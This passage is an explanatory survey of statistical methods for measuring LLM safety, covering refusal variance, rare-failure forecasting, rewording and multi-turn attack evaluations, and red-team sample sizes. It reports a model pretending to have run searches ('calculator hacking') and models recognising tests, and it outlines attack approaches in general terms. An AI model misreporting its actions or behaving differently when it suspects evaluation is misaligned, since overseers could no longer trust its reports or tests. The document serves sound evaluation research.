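At a fixed temperature, "all of them" means five responses, including the one being tested, so the true agreement is probably somewhat lower. With ten pooled responses, agreement reached 97.8%.

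A single response to each request gives an unbiased estimate of a benchmark's overall refusal rate. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 83.1% of the time overall, and one response to each of the 876 requests, drawn at random from the 20 settings, would estimate that figure with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Larsen concludes that testing each request once is not reliable enough for safety work. That is true of claims about individual requests, but it doesn't imply that a benchmark's overall refusal rate is off by 7.5 points.

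The majority label is also a poor target for a safety test. If a model refuses a request 11 times out of 20 and complies 9 times, its majority label is a refusal, although its probability of complying is close to one half. Larsen's advice to draw at least three responses per request is meant for recovering that label, so an evaluator can't use it to decide how many responses are needed to find harmful ones.

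Some of the measured instability comes from the labels themselves. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label on average, but this fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The judge also labeled identical responses inconsistently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge did not give all five the same label. Requests for copyrighted text were the most unstable category, with 89% falling below the stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Refusals therefore vary most where people might also disagree about whether the response is harmful.

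### A probability for each prompt

Longjohn, Kher and colleagues developed a method for making claims about individual prompts, first in a 2025 workshop paper and then in an extended version by Kher and colleagues. The method is *Bayesian*, meaning the evaluator represents their beliefs about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates it as data come in.

The unknown quantity is a prompt's pass rate, for instance the probability that the model refuses it. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution over possible pass rates before seeing any responses. If this is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the model passes r times in n responses, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is

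Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

With α = β = 1, every pass rate is equally likely at the start. After ten refusals in ten responses, the posterior is Beta(11, 1). The probability that the refusal rate is above 95% is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or only 43%. Raising that probability to 95% would take 58 refusals in a row.

The evaluator can combine the posteriors for all prompts into a distribution for any summary of the benchmark, such as the mean, the worst pass rate or the number of prompts above a threshold. Kher and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the 80 opening prompts of MT-Bench, which asks a judge to choose between two models' answers. The models appeared tied on average, but the judge preferred one with a probability above 0.75 on 23 prompts and the other on about 20, so each model was reliably better on some prompts.

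They also argue that a single run makes systems look more reliable than they are. On GAIA, a test that requires web searches, an agent using GPT-5.4 nano solved 17 of 27 tasks in one greedy run, but the most likely number of tasks with a pass rate above 0.9 was six. These two figures measure different things, so the comparison is partly unfair. An agent with a 0.6 chance on every task would solve about 16 of the 27 in one run and have no task above 0.9. The averages are a fairer comparison, and they were closer, at 63% in the single run and 54% in the posterior. With only 27 tasks, chance could produce a gap of that size between one random run and the true average.

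The worst pass rate is a better argument for the method. On JailbreakBench, the posterior gave a 90% probability that the tested model refused at least one harmful request less than 2% of the time. A single run would have recorded that request as one failure, the same as a chance failure on a request that the model usually refuses.

#### Choosing the next prompt

Repeated sampling uses a lot of compute, especially for agents that take many steps per task. Kher and colleagues reduce this by using the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next. To count the prompts with a pass rate above some threshold, their program computes the probability γ that each prompt's pass rate is below the threshold. The uncertainty about that prompt is γ(1 − γ), which is largest when γ is 0.5 and close to zero when γ is near 0 or 1. The program estimates how much one more response to each prompt would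 reduce this uncertainty, samples from the prompt with the largest expected reduction, updates its posterior and repeats.

On the two agent benchmarks, this needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on average than going through the prompts in turn, and on MT-Bench it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, with the threshold at 0.95, it needed almost as many. The model refused most of those requests nearly every time, and as the calculation above indicates, even ten refusals out of ten don't establish that the refusal rate is above 95%. The program therefore kept sampling the same large group of prompts. With thresholds of 0.8 or below, a few refusals were enough to show that a prompt's refusal rate was above the threshold, and the program needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

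Choosing prompts this way would invalidate the confidence intervals that Miller and Scholten et al. use, because those assume the evaluator fixed the number of responses in advance. The posterior remains valid, but it depends on the prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian benchmark score called Bayes@N, warns that an evaluator could pick a prior to exaggerate a model's performance. It asks users to document their priors and report *credible intervals*, ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability under the posterior.

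### One success or success every time

Capability claims often allow a model several attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The pass@k formula also gives the probability of at least one harmful response in k draws, where p is the probability that a single response is harmful.

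An evaluator does not know p, and substituting the observed success rate gives biased results. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts. The substitution gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The unbiased estimate is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain a success, as in the leak@k formula. With c successes in n attempts, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

which gives 78% here. The equivalent estimate for pass^k is the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded, C(c, k) / C(n, k). Both need at least k attempts per task.

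A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its tasks, and an evaluator cannot calculate it from the average success rate. Consider model A, which solves each task half the time, and model B, which always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 60% | B |
| pass@2 | 75% | 60% | A |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 60% | A |
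| pass^2 | 25% | 60% | B |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 60% | B |

Someone who can easily check the answers should choose A. For example, a programmer with good automatic tests can run A ten times and keep a version that passes. Someone who must rely on the first answer should choose B, particularly if they know in advance which tasks B can do. A claim that one of these models is "more capable" is incomplete without the number of attempts and a way to recognise a success.

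Anthropic writes in a guide that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That describes model A but not model B, whose scores stay the same however many attempts it gets. Real benchmarks contain both kinds of task. Anthropic also advises that when a leading model fails a task on all 100 attempts, a broken task or faulty grading is a more likely explanation than an incapable model.

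Researchers at Princeton University argue for measuring consistency as well as average success. In comments on a draft NIST guide, they call accuracy "necessary but insufficient", citing more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. They describe the findings as preliminary but in line with reports of agents that do well on benchmarks and worse in real use.

In a safety test, a "success" is usually a harmful response, so a high pass@k is bad.

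### Scoring answers by log-probability

For some questions, an evaluator can score the model without sampling a response. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the evaluator can take the log-probability that the model gives the token "B" and convert it to a probability. That probability is pᵢ itself, so sampling adds no randomness to the score. For the 200 questions in the earlier example, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, slightly lower than with ten sampled responses per question. Miller recommends this method wherever the interface returns probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first. Defenders of sampling thus have no objection to exact probabilities when they are easy to compute and measure what the evaluator wants to know.

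They do not always answer the right question. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of a correct answer is a sum over every line of reasoning it might produce:

P(correct) = sum over reasoning r of P(r | question) × P(correct answer | question, r)

A model may be much better at a problem when it can work through it before answering. The probability it assigns to "B" immediately after the question doesn't reflect that reasoning, so Miller recommends sampling for tests where the model reasons first.

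Even without reasoning first, a model may not begin its response with an answer letter. Suppose its first token is "The" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06 and "B" with 0.04. An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of "A" and "B" would conclude that the model prefers A. But if the responses beginning with "The" say "The answer is B" 80% of the time, the model answers B with probability 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.76.

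Scoring whole written answers by their probability also tends to favor short answers over long ones. Different wordings of the same answer split its probability between them, so a model that would usually give the right answer may assign each wording of it less probability than a wrong answer that has only one wording. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length is a common way to correct for length, but it can change which answer scores highest.

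Any such probability also applies only to one set of decoding settings, which may not be the settings that users have.

In safety tests, the first token is an especially poor predictor of whether a response is harmful. In the small tree at the start, half of the compliant answers were too vague to be harmful. A model may also open with a warning and then give the harmful information. The evaluator needs the probability that the whole response is harmful, and estimating it usually requires sampling complete responses and judging them.

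### Where the averages stop helping

The statistical tools above work well when the event being counted is fairly common. Suppose a model gives harmful responses with an average probability of 0.0001, and an evaluator draws one response to each of 2,000 prompts. The same design measured average accuracy with a standard error of 1.1 points, but here the evaluator would find no harmful responses about 82% of the time. Otherwise, the estimated rate would be at least 0.0005, which is five times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, but no single test can produce a value close to the true rate.

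The usual standard error also fails in this case. It depends on the variation in the scores, so 2,000 harmless responses give a standard error of exactly zero. A Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this mistake and gives a one-sided upper limit of about 0.15%. A Bayesian estimate avoids it too, but the prior largely determines the result. A Beta(1, 1) prior gives a posterior mean of about 0.05%, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, gives half that.

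Methods that estimate a model's average score from fewer prompts can miss dangerous weaknesses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from educational testing that estimates how informative each question is. Using results from 192 models, they found that about ten well-chosen prompts could closely reproduce a model's score on several safety benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. This could greatly reduce the cost of comparing models' general tendency to refuse. But if a model has a dangerous weakness on one of the prompts left out, the short test gives no direct evidence of it.

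The adaptive method of Kher and colleagues can also miss rare failures. With a threshold of 0.8, it treats a prompt that the model has refused ten times in a row as nearly settled and samples further responses to other prompts instead. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.001 would be refused ten times in a row 99% of the time. An evaluator could raise the threshold to 0.999, but with a uniform prior, it would take about 3,000 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a single prompt met it.

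## The case that prompts and deployment conditions matter more

An evaluator could compute the exact probability that a model responds harmfully to one prompt and still know little about how the model will behave once people use it. Users word the same request in many ways, lead up to it over several turns, and connect the model to tools and documents that no test included. On this view, evaluators should test a wider range of these conditions before they measure the model's behavior on any single prompt more precisely.

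Burden, Cebrian and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, describe risk as a chain of probabilities. For a type of user u, a conversation c and an output y, the expected harm is

sum over u, c and y of P(u) × P(c | u) × P(y | c, u) × harm(y)

The output distribution is only the third factor. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of that factor more accurate for the conversations the evaluator chose, but it doesn't show which conversations users will have.

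### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues measured how much the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful response. They asked xAI's Grok-3 for 25 ordinary rewrites of each of their 313 harmful requests. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests related to biological security, which left 309. They then estimated the harm probability of each rewrite by importance sampling, which draws responses from a less safe version of the model being tested and reweights them.

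Many of the probabilities moved by several orders of magnitude. One request, picked at random, asked for help in spreading prejudice:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Suppose an evaluator can sample only 25 responses from Llama-3.1-8B. If these estimates are right, sampling all 25 with the original wording gives about a 0.0003% chance of getting a harmful response, while sampling one for each of the 25 rewrites gives at least a 28% chance.

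The table compares one original prompt with the worst of 25 rewrites, so there would be some gap even if the original were a typical wording. The smallest estimates are very uncertain, because 10,000 ordinary samples could not confirm a probability of one in ten million. The large estimates are more reliable, because when Angell and colleagues sampled normally from the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful responses appeared in fewer than 10,000 draws.

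In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly compared rewording with repetition. They gave five models 370 harmful requests at temperature zero, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests were safe in the original form but drew an unsafe response in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests drew an unsafe response in the original form, and 27.8% did in at least one of the five.

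They also sent the original wording five times to two of the models. No request went from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their exact words. This test used temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness that repeated sampling is meant to explore, so it is weaker evidence against repeated sampling than it seems. At temperature 1, the 10,000-sample test described earlier found many harmful responses that a single greedy response did not reveal. The two experiments used different models and very different numbers of responses, so they do not settle whether wording or chance matters more in ordinary use.

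No single form drew the most unsafe responses from every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, six were statistically significant, and in most of those the reworded form drew fewer unsafe responses. An evaluator therefore can't replace the original with one "harder" wording. Failures also clustered on the same requests. If the forms had failed independently at their observed rates, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed in at least one form, but only 12% to 28% did. Rewording existing requests is thus a poor substitute for adding new ones.

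Rewording also made the models refuse harmless prompts. Of 250 such prompts, the models answered 6% to 18% in their original form but refused them in another. The instability may therefore be a general property of these models and not a specific weakness in their safety training. Responses seem especially unstable for requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that about 25% of its sets of five paraphrases drew a mixture of safe and unsafe responses, and another 21% drew only unsafe ones.

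### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

If harm probabilities vary this much between prompts, a few prompts may account for most of the risk, and a small test set will probably not include them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how dangerous those prompts would be. For each test prompt they measured the probability that a response shows a chosen behaviour, which they called the *elicitation probability*. If a hundred attacks are judged by one response each and all fail, they all score zero, but their elicitation probabilities still differ, and the largest ones give information about what a larger set of prompts would include.

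Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into Q(n).

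In effect, the forecast multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. The logarithm has shrunk to three quarters of its size, from −4 to −3 in base 10, so the forecast continues to −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27:

| One prompt in | Has a probability above | Basis |
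|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | test set |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | test set |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

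The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to get from log-probabilities but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and searched them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

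Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their estimates of each prompt's harm probability. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The researchers pooled the 7,725 rewrites, estimated F from a random 30% of them and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close to the observed values, but the test was easy because the researchers appear to have split the rewrites individually instead of keeping each request's rewrites together. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request would fall in the 70% is about 0.01%, so nearly every "unseen" prompt would have had a reworded version in the 30% used to estimate F.

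On its own, the formula also cannot estimate the risk from prompts too rare to appear in the test set. If no test prompt exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however large n is. When one prompt in 10,000 exceeds τ, a test set of 2,300 prompts will contain no such prompt 79% of the time. Extending a fitted line, as Jones and colleagues do, avoids a forecast of zero but relies on the trend remaining linear.

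#### What the trend describes

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), question whether such a trend describes the model. Each point on the line is a different prompt, so the trend may reflect how harmfulness is distributed across prompts more than how the model's outputs are distributed in any one situation. They consider the two kinds of estimate complementary.

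An experiment by Jones and colleagues supports this reading. They compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same target model. In the example they plot, Sonnet's prompts had a higher maximum elicitation probability, and that maximum rose faster as the number of prompts grew. Because the target was the same, the difference came from the prompts. A developer can still use the forecast to plan for a particular stream of prompts, but can't treat its slope as a property of the target model.

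#### When the line bends

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the forecast's errors come from. With only ten points, random error in the fitted line tends to push forecasts up, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. But the forecast can be far too low if the true curve bends upwards, or if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

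In one constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and prompts optimised to extract it made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary prompts, and no method of fitting a line to those scores can account for the extraction prompts.

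The problem also occurred with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models so that their worst cases follow the line more closely, and doing so reduced the squared error on these prompts by a factor of about three. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer.

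### Whole conversations

The forecasts above treat each prompt as a separate event, but a user can approach a harmful request gradually. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, estimated the probability that a whole conversation contains a catastrophic response.

They took 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but milder questions, and a program linked questions with similar meanings to form a graph. A conversation is a sequence of questions drawn from this graph under a stated rule. One rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text, one follows links between related questions, and one adapts by moving towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. For each goal and rule, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses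 and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. These are the median intervals for four of the six models on cybercrime:

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Linked questions | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% |

The choice of rule greatly changes the results. Random questions with jailbreaks were the most effective approach against DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who used only that rule would have reported a much lower risk for Claude Sonnet 4 than one who used the adaptive rule. Wang and colleagues also observed that models sometimes answered a question in a longer conversation after refusing it when it was asked alone.

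They call these intervals certificates, and each one covers a space of up to ten billion possible question sequences. The interval is valid because the 50 conversations are independent draws from the chosen rule, and the size of the space does not strengthen the guarantee. The interval applies only to that rule, with those questions and that judge. Real users do not pick questions from this graph, so the result does not mean that 72% of real conversations about cybercrime with DeepSeek-R1 end in catastrophe.

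Fifty conversations are also too few for claims about the tail. Even when none of them contains a catastrophic response, as with Nova Premier under two of the rules, the upper limit on the rate of such responses is 7%. Getting that limit below one in 10,000 would take roughly 37,000 conversations without a failure for each combination of goal and rule.

### Tests on deployment traffic

A developer that already serves a model to the public can take prompts from its users' conversations, which are a better source than any generator. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. They use an automated judge to measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs.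 After release, they run the same judge on real traffic and compare the rates.

The simulation draws one response per conversation, which is enough to estimate an overall rate. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the true rate. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in 7.

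A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did almost as well on GPT-5.4. It was more accurate than the simulation for 9 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation was not significantly better overall. The simulation did better where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error concerned a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to its own users' conversations, which kept the model and prompts the same as in deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, which points to differences in the software and tools around the model. They calculate that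 without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This supports half of the argument against focusing on single prompts, because deployment conditions mattered a great deal but differences in prompts did not cause most of the largest errors.

Tools are hard to reproduce because their results depend on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agents. With only basic information, its imitations fooled a second model trying to detect them 11.6% of the time. With access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only network services, they fooled it 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected if the second model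 were guessing.

### Why each axis needs the other

Angell and colleagues accept that the harm probability for one prompt is a poor predictor of harm in deployment. They conclude that evaluations must cover rare events among both inputs and outputs. Their rewriting experiment supports this, because an evaluator who drew a few responses to each wording would miss most of the shifts they found. If a rewrite raises the harm probability from one in ten million to one in a thousand, 25 responses to each version will almost certainly all be harmless. Measuring how much prompts matter therefore requires good estimates of the output distribution.

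The forecasts have the same dependence. Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, because single responses to failed attacks leave nothing to extrapolate. Deployment simulation doesn't need these probabilities, but it is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is the same idea as importance sampling, applied to prompts.

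All these methods assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when prompts change, and they point out that attackers adapt to the model they face. Williams and colleagues add that new tools, world events and more capable models change what people ask. Checking that test prompts resemble recent traffic offers limited protection. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

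A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In one set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% of the time in real use.

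If a model recognises a prompt as a test, sampling a million responses gives a precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognises a test, not of how it behaves in real use. But a model can respond only to the text and tool results it receives, so it can't distinguish a test from real use unless something in them differs. Replaying real conversations removes most of these differences, but not those that will arise only after release, such as a mention of an event that hasn't happened yet.

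## How many samples red-teaming needs

When red-teamers try to make a model misbehave and none of their attempts succeeds, the model may be safe, or they may have made too few attempts. How many they need depends on how rare the failures are, how much failure rates differ between prompts, and how often the judge makes mistakes.

### Seeing one failure

An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs (1 − p)^n, the probability that n independent trials all miss it, to be at most 0.05. This gives

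n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p.

| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 520 trials show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these sample-size requirements with the sizes of eight public test sets. Seven are large enough to test for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to test for 1 in 1,000.

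Even a test of the required size gives weaker evidence of safety than the 95% suggests. Suppose a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 trials and an acceptable one once in 2,000. The dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure, and the acceptable model has a 22% chance. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only about 4.5. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and regards releasing a dangerous model as 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. That regulator needs odds of 100 to 1 that the model is acceptable, which takes 9,204 trials without a failure.

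Kaur also calculates that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a dangerous model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, a clean result in 520 trials is 1.4 times as strong. Both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, because the dangerous model would fail about five times in 520 trials and the acceptable one two or three times. The calculation therefore does not mean that a clean result outweighs proof of danger.

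One trial by a skilled tester can provide far more evidence than one prompt from a fixed list. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Getting the same increase from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a bad response, if dangerous models respond badly to 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones to 1 in 2,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack's success rate against dangerous models is therefore a poor guide to how much its failure should change the odds. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt in response to the last answer.

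### Telling two models apart

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

Take two models that fail 1% and 2% of the time, with n independent trials of each. The standard error of the difference between their observed rates is

√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n) = √(0.0295 / n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.01 equal to 2.80 × √(0.0295 / n) gives about 2,300 trials for each model. The same calculation for other pairs of rates gives:

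| Failure rates | Trials of each model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 2%, an evaluator who runs 300 trials on each would expect three failures from the first and six from the second, and would detect the difference less than one time in five. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model, according to Kaur. With the largest of the eight public sets, which has 2,100 prompts, an evaluator would detect that fall 59% of the time.

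Most published comparisons use far fewer prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts and that some researchers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets can be enough when the effect is large, as in the first row of the table.

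Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 250 harmless prompts, o1 responded appropriately to 232 and Claude to 222. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so this dataset alone does not establish that o1 refuses fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a chart, and their test treated the two sets of results as unrelated even though both models answered the same prompts. The paired analysis that Miller recommends might have detected a difference. Beyer and colleagues still consider the overall findings of Guan and colleagues sound because larger internal datasets support them.

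All these counts assume independent trials. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n prompts give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For groups of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so comparing 1% with 2% takes about 7,800 prompts per model instead of 2,300.

Repeated responses to one prompt are correlated in the same way. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts affected. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

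### Why an average rate is not enough

Red-teamers often try each prompt many times and count it as broken if any try succeeds. Models with the same average failure rate can then get very different results:

| How a 1% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| A tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time | 1% | 7% | 10% |
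| One prompt in 100 always fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |

As with pass@k, an evaluator has to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^k for each prompt and average the results. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives 63% for 100 tries in every row. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions, to explain why this shortcut can overstate success over many tries.

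Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed the effect in Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 decoding settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, so an evaluator who measured only single responses would have concluded that temperature hardly mattered. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature, because higher temperatures reduced the success probability for many requests while raising it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others.

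### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that *attack success rate* usually means the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, though the name suggests the share of attempts. Researchers also differ in how many attempts they allow per request. In one published comparison, a new attack scored 89% with 392 responses per request, and an established one scored 31% with one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, so the scores do not show which attack is better.

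Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that researchers compare any new attack that uses many tries with simply repeating the plain request. When they sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also criticise the 160 requests. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten political requests, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. Some of the requests counted in the 83% may therefore have been acceptable to answer.

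They set two conditions for comparing two rates meaningfully. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, such as success in one try on the same kinds of request, and each must measure its quantity accurately. A usable result therefore states the decoding settings, the judge and the number of tries, as in "at least one harmful response in 100 tries on 92 of 400 requests". Developers rarely report this much detail. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

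Small differences in implementation also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and input filtering. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Each run used only 100 requests, so chance could account for part of the range.

### Forecasting success at more tries

Testing every prompt a thousand times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer tries. A simple method measures each prompt's success rate p in, say, 100 tries and estimates the chance of at least one success in k tries as 1 − (1 − p)^k. This estimate tends to be too low. For example, a prompt with a true success probability of 0.002 has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 tries, and the estimate is then zero for any k. The prompt's actual chance of succeeding at least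 once in 1,000 tries is 86%.

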